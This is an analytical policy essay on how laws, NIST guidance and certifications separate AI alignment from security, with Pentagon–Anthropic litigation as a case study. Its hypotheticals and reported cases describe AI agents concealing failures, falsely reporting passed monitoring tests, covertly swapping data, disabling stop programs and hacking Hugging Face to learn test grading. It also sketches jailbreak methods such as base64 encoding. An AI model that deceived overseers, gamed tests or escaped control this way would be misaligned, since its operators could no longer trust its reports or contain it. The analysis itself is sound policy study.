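As of early December 2026, three major federal proposals were before Congress, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. A model could be dangerous because it is misaligned or because criminals can easily steal or misuse it. Whether the regulator could tell these problems apart would depend largely on the choice of evaluations.

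Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, may go furthest on alignment. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Unless the final text limits this liability to disasters, it could cover modest harm that a model does when no attacker is involved.

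### A concealed failure

Suppose the shop's refund agent runs on one of these models, and nobody has tampered with it. One night the payment service rejects 400 refunds of £50 each. The agent's log shows that it noticed the problem, but in the morning the agent tells the owner that every customer has been paid. Article 15 doesn't apply, because refunds are not a high-risk use.

Under the Code, the duties fall on the model's developer. The unpaid refunds are a matter of "performance reliability". The false report could count as misalignment with human intent or as a tendency to deceive, both of which the Code treats as possible sources of systemic risk. However, the Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs, so a single false report may not qualify. If user complaints revealed a pattern, the developer would have to consider whether it could still justify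 accepting the risk and, if not, update its report to the AI Office. It probably wouldn't need to file an incident report, since £20,000 in late refunds is unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

California and New York would not require an incident report either. Their deception category covers only models that deceive their *developer*, and this agent deceived the shop. Both laws mention evading a user's control only in their definition of catastrophic risk, which requires at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in harm.

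Now suppose the same model works in its developer's laboratory and has to test a program that watches for stolen weights. The test crashes, and the model reports a pass. It has deceived the developer, and has arguably subverted the developer's monitoring by leaving a possible fault undiscovered. If this also shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and, once the RAISE Act takes effect, within 72 hours in New York. The developer would be the first to judge whether it does, and would have an obvious interest in the answer. Under the Code, the event would at most be a "near miss", which can require the developer to update its report on the model but not to file a separate incident report.

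If the developer had meanwhile announced that its monitoring worked, it might not have broken either state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, and the developer had believed its model.

The state laws also exclude deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Gemini 3.1 Pro's covert data swap happened in a scenario of this kind, so the same result in a developer's own tests would not count as an incident. The exclusion is sensible, because without it developers would have a reason not to test for deception.

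### Misalignment below the catastrophic threshold

Laws that name loss of control reduce the confusion between alignment and security. A California developer asked about a model that circumvents oversight can't answer by reporting how well the company secures the model's weights. European developers must consider misalignment as a propensity of the model, even if no attacker is involved. Product rules contain no similar requirements.

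A drawback of these laws is that they address alignment failures mainly as a possible cause of disaster. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent sold goods below cost, tried to do things it couldn't do, and misled company staff. The losses were trivial, and the state definitions of an incident would not have covered them. But misleading people about a vending machine may reveal a tendency that would be dangerous in a more important job.

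Small harms can also add up. Suppose 10,000 shops use agents built on the same model, each shop handles 50,000 refunds a year, and the agents underpay each refund by £2. Those 500 million underpayments total £1 billion a year, which exceeds the states' $1 billion threshold. But because they are separate, a court might not call them a "single incident". The underpayment would also have to amount to theft or to evading control. The EU's idea of risk that spreads at scale fits this case better, although a provider could object that underpaying customers doesn't require the capabilities of the most advanced models.

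Legislators had good reason to set a high bar for incident reports. If a model completed 10 million tasks a day and concealed a failure in one of every 100,000, requiring a report on each concealed failure would produce 100 reports a day, most of them trivial. Regular statistics would be easier to manage. The Code already requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Those updates could include how often a model conceals failures from the people it works for.

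## Trustworthiness in NIST documents

Much of the US federal government's vocabulary for AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements, tests and technical guidance. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, and its AI guidance is voluntary, unlike the enforceable rules written by legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, states that it creates no legal requirement and no legal defence.

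Voluntary definitions still matter because other writers borrow them. Vassilev and colleagues intend theirs to inform later standards and practice guides. A purchasing department can also copy a NIST definition into a binding contract, along with any ambiguity in it.

### Seven characteristics, without alignment

NIST's central AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which helps organisations manage the risks of systems they build or use. In its third section, NIST lists the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

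- validity and reliability;
- safety;
- security and resilience;
- accountability and transparency;
- explainability and interpretability;
- protection of privacy;
- fairness, including control of harmful bias.

NIST's diagram of the characteristics of trustworthy AI shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. NIST does not list alignment among these characteristics.

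Of the trustworthiness characteristics NIST lists, validity comes closest to alignment. NIST takes its definition of validation from the ISO 9000 standard, where it means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. This goes further than checking that the system conforms to a written specification. A refund agent that keeps costs down by turning away honest customers may conform to its specification, but a good validation exercise would show that it is unfit for handling refunds.

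Validation is much less likely to expose an objective that the agent learned in training and that matches the requirements on most claims. NIST recommends test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 test claims are fair claims from customers who seldom complain, an agent could refuse all 20 and still score 98%. Separate results for those customers would show a score of zero, but NIST says only that accuracy measurements "may" include separate results for different segments of the data.

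### Definitions that run into each other

NIST starts from the ISO/IEC definitions for most of these terms, then adds its own explanations. Most of the overlap between the terms comes from those explanations.

| Term | Core meaning | What NIST adds | What it then overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure | A goal of "overall correctness" | Accuracy |
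| Robustness | Maintaining performance in varied circumstances | Minimising harm to people in unexpected settings | Safety |
| Safety | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment | The ability to shut down or modify a system that deviates from its intended function | Controllability |
| Resilience | Withstanding adverse events or unexpected changes | Coping with adversarial use, abuse and misuse | Security |
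| Security | Protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability | Resilience, along with ways to prevent and recover from attacks | Robustness |

The addition to reliability changes the result for agent B, which pays £48 on every claim when it should pay £50. If a clerk typed £48 into the requirement, the agent performs as required but isn't correct.

The two parts of robustness can also conflict. Suppose the shop's order database fails and the refund agent starts to receive scrambled histories. One agent stops and passes every claim to staff, which keeps harm to a minimum but does not maintain performance. Another keeps deciding claims at its usual speed and with nearly its usual accuracy, but pays a few large sums to the wrong people. A tester would prefer the second agent under the core definition alone, but the first under NIST's addition.

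Resilience is the most loosely defined of these terms. NIST describes it both as withstanding adverse events and as returning to normal after them. It calls security and resilience "related but distinct", yet includes resilience in security. By NIST's account, a shop has therefore improved its security if its agent recovers quickly from a burst pipe above the server room, although nobody attacked it. The EU AI Act would classify the same recovery as robustness.

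Overlaps like these do limited damage in a voluntary framework with no pass marks, but they make it easy to count one piece of evidence several times. A supplier that has tested its agent against hidden instructions in receipts could cite the result under robustness, because a hostile receipt is one of the varied circumstances. It could cite the same result under resilience, because the receipt is adversarial use, and again under security. The buyer would see three satisfied entries and might not notice that they all came from one test.

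### Where control and misaligned objectives appear

The framework comes closest to addressing loss of control in its advice on safety. NIST recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in systems that deviate from "intended or expected functionality". This is sensible for a system that doesn't try to hide what it does, but it would have been less useful against Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simulated laboratory, where the model swapped the data and reported a normal run.

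In 2024 NIST added a companion to the framework, the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). NIST's January 2026 request for information on agent security includes models that "pursue misaligned objectives" among its security risks, and it refers readers to the profile for material on "information security". A reader concerned about a misaligned agent is therefore sent to advice on protecting information. That advice is relevant if an agent leaks customers' addresses, but it is little help to a customer whose fair claim an agent refused.

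### Warnings against substitution

NIST is clearer than its definitions might suggest that evidence of one desirable property doesn't establish another. Its framework lists "highly secure but unfair systems" as undesirable, along with systems that are accurate but opaque, or secure, private and transparent but inaccurate. NIST also states that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, and that a system can still be unfair after its developers have reduced harmful bias. For example, its predictions may be roughly balanced across demographic groups while people with disabilities can't use it.

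These warnings would help with the shop's recruitment agent, which was accurate, robust and secure but rejected every applicant with a career gap. Fairness is one of the seven characteristics, so a buyer who worked through the list would have to ask about those applicants. The list would help less with the agent that had learned to prefer long applications, because only a careful check of validity would reveal that preference.

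The framework also offers two conflicting ways to judge a weak result. NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". By that standard, a refund agent that scores 98 for consistency, 95 for handling unusual requests and 47 for resistance to fraud should be rated 47, and its supplier should not advertise the average of 80. But NIST also expects organisations to trade characteristics off against one another, and leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement. A supplier could therefore defend the 47 as a reasonable trade-off for fast and consistent service.

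NIST says people should make such decisions transparently and be able to justify them. A supplier that followed this advice could still accept a 47, but would have to show it to the buyer.

### Misaligned outputs in the attack taxonomy

The attack taxonomy is narrower than the framework, which is mostly an advantage. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. They classify attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse.

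NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning cites the Risk Management Framework as the source of its concepts of security, resilience and robustness. However, the taxonomy describes robustness as the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy, whereas the framework defines it as steady performance in varied circumstances. An agent that ignores hidden instructions but misreads every receipt in French is robust by the taxonomy's definition but not by the framework's. A supplier could cite NIST for whichever meaning suited its test results. The request for information avoids this problem in its statement of NIST's legal authority, which refers specifically to "robustness to adversarial attacks".

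The taxonomy's index lists "Misaligned Outputs" under integrity violations, in which an attacker makes a system fail at its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker instead. The entry therefore concerns misalignment with the owner caused by an attacker. If an attacker uses hidden text to trick the refund agent into paying £900, the payment is a misaligned output even if the agent was trying to follow the shop's policy. The taxonomy has no entry for the agent refusing a fair claim because of an objective it learned in training, since nobody attacked it.

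Vassilev and colleagues also use "align" for training that brings a model closer to human preferences, for the restrictions that stop a model from producing harmful output ("safety alignment"), and for prompts that fit a model to a particular business task. A model prompted to act as a concise financial assistant is aligned in this last sense, even if it would help a customer hide money from the tax authorities.

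Their explanation of jailbreaks is more helpful for understanding alignment than any of these uses. Some jailbreaks exploit competing objectives by setting a model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training. For instance, a user may tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic yes, which makes it less likely to refuse.

Other jailbreaks exploit mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to more kinds of input than its safety training does. An attacker might write a forbidden request in base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model can read base64, but its refusal training didn't cover it. The CoinRun agent had a similar mismatch, because its skill at running and jumping carried over to levels where its goal no longer matched the reward.

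Translating a request into a less common language can work in the same way, but the same failure could also happen by accident. For example, a customer in the Faroe Islands might write to the refund agent in Faroese, and the agent might interpret the claim correctly but skip the identity check that it always makes in English. The taxonomy covers this failure if a fraudster chose Faroese on purpose, but not if an honest customer was writing in her own language, although the same repair would fix both cases.

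Vassilev and colleagues also warn that evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could find, and that each evaluation describes a model at one moment. Passing an attack test is therefore limited evidence even of security, the property the test was designed to measure.

### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

In 2026, NIST used several categories for agents that go wrong on their own. In a January request for information, it counted them as a security risk if they threatened confidentiality, integrity or availability.

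In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the federal government's new term for AI.) NIST's summary lists attacks on AI systems separately from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

The most precise definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, where these serve to define the scope of the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An agent that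 obeys a prompt injection or a planted backdoor was therefore instructed, and the three agencies do not treat such an attack as the primary cause of a control incident.

Applied to the refund agent, the definition gives these results:

| What happens | Classification |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in a receipt makes the agent pay £900 | A cybersecurity incident, since an adversary directed the payment |
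| Nobody tells it to, but the agent raises its own £200 payment limit to clear a backlog | A control incident |
| The agent tries to raise the limit, and a separate check blocks the change | A control "near-miss" |
| The agent refuses fair claims from customers who seldom complain | Probably neither, since deciding claims is within the scope of its task |
| The owner tells the agent to stall every claim, and it does | Neither, since its operator instructed it |

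The agencies also point out that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to. But an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authority.

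This definition separates misalignment from security better than anything in the Risk Management Framework. It also settles whose intentions count, because the relevant policies are the operator's. That leaves two gaps. An agent aligned with a dishonest owner never causes a control incident, however badly customers fare. An agent that pursues the wrong objective within its permissions probably doesn't cause one either, so the definition covers misalignment only when the agent exceeds a limit.

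Investigators may also struggle to apply the test, because poisoned data and accidentally bad data can produce identical models. If they examine the agent after it raises its own limit, they may be unable to tell whether it acted on a planted trigger. The classification would then depend on records of where the training data came from.

Descriptions of the guidance can easily blur this distinction. The agencies headed their document "Joint Cybersecurity Information", although its main subject is a type of incident that they define separately from a cybersecurity incident. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) calls the agents "rogue", which suggests defiance, but the agencies' examples also include an agent that exploits a misconfigured setting. The summary of an opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the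 victims?* (Parnes, 2026), calls NIST's guidance for rogue agents an "AI safety playbook".

On 9 November, a few weeks after the agencies defined control incidents, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next attack taxonomy, SP 2400-102, for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. NIST still arranges the taxonomy by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This works well for an agent that a fraudster has hijacked, but there is no obvious place for an agent that raised its own payment limit, because that case has no attacker. A reference to the definition of a control incident would at least help readers who are looking for such a case.

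### A test of Kimi K3's hacking ability

NIST also publishes evaluations of particular models through its AI centre, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In slides for a January workshop, NIST (2026) described the centre's role as testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures how often a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack. NIST reported the success rates with 95% confidence intervals. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of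 76.2% for the top US models, which the study did not name.

ExploitBench measures a capability, and a higher score means that a model would be more useful to a hacker. The score doesn't measure how well the model resists attack. If the shop built its refund agent on Kimi K3, the 32.2% score wouldn't indicate how easily a fraudster could hijack the agent with hidden text, if at all. The score also doesn't measure what the model tends to do when nobody asks it to attack anything.

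The overall success rate is also weak evidence of reliability. A model that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and always fails on the rest would have about the same success rate as one that succeeds a third of the time on every task, but only the first is perfectly consistent on each task. Telling them apart requires results from repeated attempts at individual tasks.

CAISI and its British partner accurately describe the benchmark as measuring "cyber capabilities", and Shen's headline is also accurate, but a shortened version could mislead. A buyer who hears that Kimi K3 did badly on a government "cyber" test could easily think the model is insecure, when the result means that it is less capable of attacking others.

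Other assessments of Chinese models have used broader terms. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports tests in which a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model could turn off a program meant to stop it, exploit weaknesses in monitoring, and carry out deceptive instructions during long tasks. "Safety" here covers both a failure of control and something close to obedience. A model that follows deceptive instructions may be doing exactly what the person giving them wants, so the remedy could be stricter refusals. But stricter refusals might do nothing about a model that disables the program meant to stop it.

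The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) distinguished two of these ideas in a joint report on Chinese models, warning that the models' "behavior and security properties" can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A benchmark of hacking ability measures neither, so a federal buyer who shared the committee's concern would need at least two more tests.

### "Super intelligence" and the revision of the framework

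President Trump announced "Super Intelligence" as the new term for AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, after more than a year of complaints that the word "artificial" was inaccurate. A week later he signed an executive order requiring it. Under the order's policy, the executive branch will use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, and "will not acknowledge" the old terms (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*).

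The order changed less than this wording suggests. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that it applies to official communications, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. It uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new name covers the same systems as the old one. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation that might change the definition or the wording of statutes.

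NIST immediately adopted the term "super intelligence" on its website, but only in places. Its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September, when it was last changed. The page's menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" and plans for a profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It used the new name on 24 November when it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

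The new draft of the attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), has almost the same abstract as the 2025 edition, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". In the opening, "NIST Trustworthy and Responsible AI report" has become "NIST Special Publication 2400 report". The abstract's account of attacks doesn't depend on either phrase, so the renaming makes the definitions neither clearer nor more confused.

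The new term creates its own ambiguity. AI researchers commonly use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Under the order, it also covers a program that sorts refund claims. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, already uses the term in a framework for examining how banks use the technology in ordinary work such as customer service and fraud detection. The framework has separate parts for operational resilience, cybersecurity and performance monitoring, so an examiner can still distinguish those subjects. But a company that reads about "SI control incidents" might wrongly assume that the guidance concerns a future machine rather than the agent it is testing today.

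NIST is also revising the Risk Management Framework itself, according to a notice on its website. Changing "AI" to "SI" throughout would leave every overlap in place. A more useful revision would give robustness and resilience separate meanings and ask whether anyone instructed the system to do what it did, which is the question behind the October definition. To cover the refund agent that quietly refuses fair claims, NIST would also have to ask whether the system pursues its intended purpose when it stays within its limits.

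## When governments replace safety with security

More than a year before the "super intelligence" order, two governments removed "safety" from the names of the institutes that test advanced AI models. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June.

### The British institute

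Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

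Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities staff had "always focussed on". This was only partly true, because when the government launched the institute in November 2023, its remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that other programmes in the department would deal with bias.

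The institute went on to support alignment research, although some critics had expected alignment to disappear too. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published by the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, warned that the institute would now cover only harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about the pilot. But Kyle also told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves", and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million for alignment research.

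Dropping bias narrowed the remit, but the new boundary is hard to apply. The shop's recruitment agent rejected every applicant with a career gap. This is bias, so it belongs to another programme, but it also happened because the model learned the wrong objective, which is what alignment researchers study.

### The American centre

The new American name contains neither "safety" nor "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He then gave the centre tasks that mostly concern security. It would write guidance on securing AI systems, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, compare American models with rival ones, and look for backdoors in the rival models. It would also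 resist foreign regulation that it considered unnecessary.

The list does not include alignment. The closest item is "covert, malicious behavior", which Lutnick mentioned only in connection with adversaries' systems. That task would not cover an American model that hid its failures from its owner, although the centre could still find the problem in other tests.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the centre as continuing the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

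The later work partly supports both. The centre's test of Kimi K3's hacking ability fits Lutnick's list well. But in January 2026 NIST, its parent agency, asked for advice on agents that pursue misaligned objectives without any attacker, and in October it helped to define control incidents. Misalignment therefore remained on the federal agenda, but as a security issue.

In both countries, the instructions that came with the new name mattered more than the name. Governments may also find security easier to pursue than safety. ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that officials can act on security quickly by enforcing existing cybersecurity and data-protection rules, whereas safety rules such as the EU AI Act can take years of consultation.

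### Languages with one word for both

The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so a German government could not have made the British change as neatly. The Chinese *anquan* is equally broad. Writers in these languages can add a qualifier, as in the German *Cybersicherheit*, but often don't, so a translator into English has to choose between "safety" and "security".

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, shows how hard it can be to choose between "safety" and "security". The Chinese title contains *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "safety". The committee's name also contains *anquan*, but its English version uses "cybersecurity". The model risks that the framework lists under "safety" include bias and unreliable output, but also theft, tampering and adversarial attacks. Theft looks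 out of place under "safety", but unreliable output would look just as out of place under "security". "Safety and security" would cover all of these risks but suggest a distinction that the drafters did not make.

The choice between "safety" and "security" can affect what is legal under the EU AI Act. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for "medical or safety reasons". The German version uses *Sicherheitsgründen*, which could equally mean "security reasons". Suppose a company wants to use cameras to spot a crane operator who is about to panic and cashiers who look nervous because they are stealing. A manager reading only the German version could think the exception covered both uses. The English version covers the crane operator much more clearly than the cashiers.

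All the language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so a court cannot just prefer the English one. It has to compare versions and consider the purpose of the rule. In its guidelines on banned practices, the European Commission reads the exception narrowly, as covering the protection of life and health but not the protection of property from theft or fraud. The German shop could not learn this from the wording of the German version alone.

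### Computer security and national security

In English, "security" is itself ambiguous, because it can mean protecting a computer system or protecting a country. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, experts agreed that AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacking, data breaches and poisoning. Most of the risks on the British institute's list instead concern people who use a model, which may itself be well protected, to attack others.

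Measures that serve one kind of security can weaken the other. Fortune (2026) reports that when an autonomous AI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a leading American model's guardrails stopped the company's security team from using it to respond. Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" and switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. Guardrails meant to keep hacking skills from criminals had hindered the victim of an attack, which then protected its computers with help from a model made in a country that Washington treats as a security threat.

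Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of security leaders similarly warned that the administration's attempt to avert an AI hacking crisis could discourage companies from building tools that find and fix vulnerabilities. The AI Now Institute, a research group, had raised the reverse problem when the British institute announced its partnership with a defence laboratory. It argued that the cyber vulnerabilities of advanced models could threaten national security if defence agencies came to depend on them.

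### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The two meanings conflicted in court in 2026, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

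Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more than its user intended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but would not give a supplier a veto. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

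Claude had done well on computer security. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had the highest cloud-security authorisations for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Both restrictions had been in place throughout.

The government's case, in an internal memo and later in court, combined several concerns that this vocabulary can separate.

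| The government's concern | What it is about | What the California court found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Computer security | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model |
| Claude could "drift" as new data arrives | Reliability | A deployed model does not change; the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement |
| Claude is a "black box" with possible hidden biases | Alignment | The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other such models |
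| Anthropic could poison a later version | Computer security, with the supplier as the adversary | The government gave no concrete reason to expect sabotage |
| Anthropic's terms restrict lawful operations | Who decides how the military uses Claude | Open insistence on contract terms is not sabotage |

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage, tamper with or otherwise undermine a national security system. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking difficult questions or refusing contract terms.

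The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a 2018 law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term, not Anthropic's political views, and that the president and the secretary should weigh such risks. At oral argument, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

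The difference between the laws may help explain why the rulings differ. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so on its face it does not require an adversary. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

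On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

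The restrictions that the majority pointed to are largely what AI developers call alignment. Training a model to refuse certain requests brings it into line with the developer's intentions. But if the model refuses a customer's lawful request, the customer may see that training as the supplier interfering with the product. They disagree about whose intentions the model should follow.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that testing cannot rule out sabotage. Some models pass standard tests and misbehave only when a prompt contains certain cues, so a military that adopts a new version has to trust whoever trained it. This is a fair reason for caution, and it weakens the reassurance Judge Lin drew from the Pentagon's own testing. But it applies to every supplier of such models, so it doesn't justify giving the label only to Anthropic unless an open disagreement over contract terms makes secret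 sabotage more likely. The government produced little evidence that it does.

The Pentagon could have gotten a model without these limits from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. Calling the disagreement a supply chain risk encourages other buyers to assume that someone found a backdoor in Claude, although nobody did.

### Safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists

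The people who work on these problems also disagree about which word applies. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, describes the two communities as clashing over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) trace much of the argument to a single event. Hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was graded. AI safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while cybersecurity specialists largely saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

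Each group is right about a different part of the event. The agents tried to get a better grade in ways nobody had authorised, which is misalignment. They reached Hugging Face because OpenAI had not contained them, which is a security failure. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have made the agents less likely to cheat.

Kapoor and Narayanan side mostly with the security specialists. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, and that extra money would do more good in control research than in alignment research. But they don't think decades-old security methods are enough, because controlling more capable agents is still unsolved. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

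The dispute also affects whom governments consult. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complains that a September Senate briefing on the dangers of AI included no specialists in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. Senators who heard only from people worried about human extinction could easily have missed the precautions that would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. A panel of only security specialists might have explained how to contain the agents without asking why they tried to cheat.

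## What company frameworks and certificates show

Most buyers cannot examine an AI model themselves, so they rely on documents from its supplier. Some are certificates or audit reports, in which an outside firm states what it checked. The largest developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold.

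Suppose a supplier offers the shop owner a refund agent with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. She wants to know whether the agent works consistently, whether fraudsters can manipulate it, and whether it tries to pay fair claims. The documents could help a good deal with the first two questions but very little with the third.

### ISO/IEC 42001: the management of AI

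ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Gierl (2026), writing for the audit firm Schellman in *ISO 42001*, says the standard has mandatory clauses numbered 4 to 10 and an annex of 38 controls. An organisation must also state its role towards each AI system the audit covers.

The audit has two stages. In Stage 1, the auditor reads policies and other documents to judge whether the management system is ready for a full audit. This usually takes one or two days, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. In Stage 2, auditors interview staff, observe how they work and collect evidence that the organisation follows its own procedures. For example, if a policy requires a review of every model before deployment,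 the auditor will ask for the review records of a model released last quarter, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. The certificate lasts three years (Cloud Security Alliance, *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*). A separate standard for certifiers, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), includes a method for calculating how long an audit should take.

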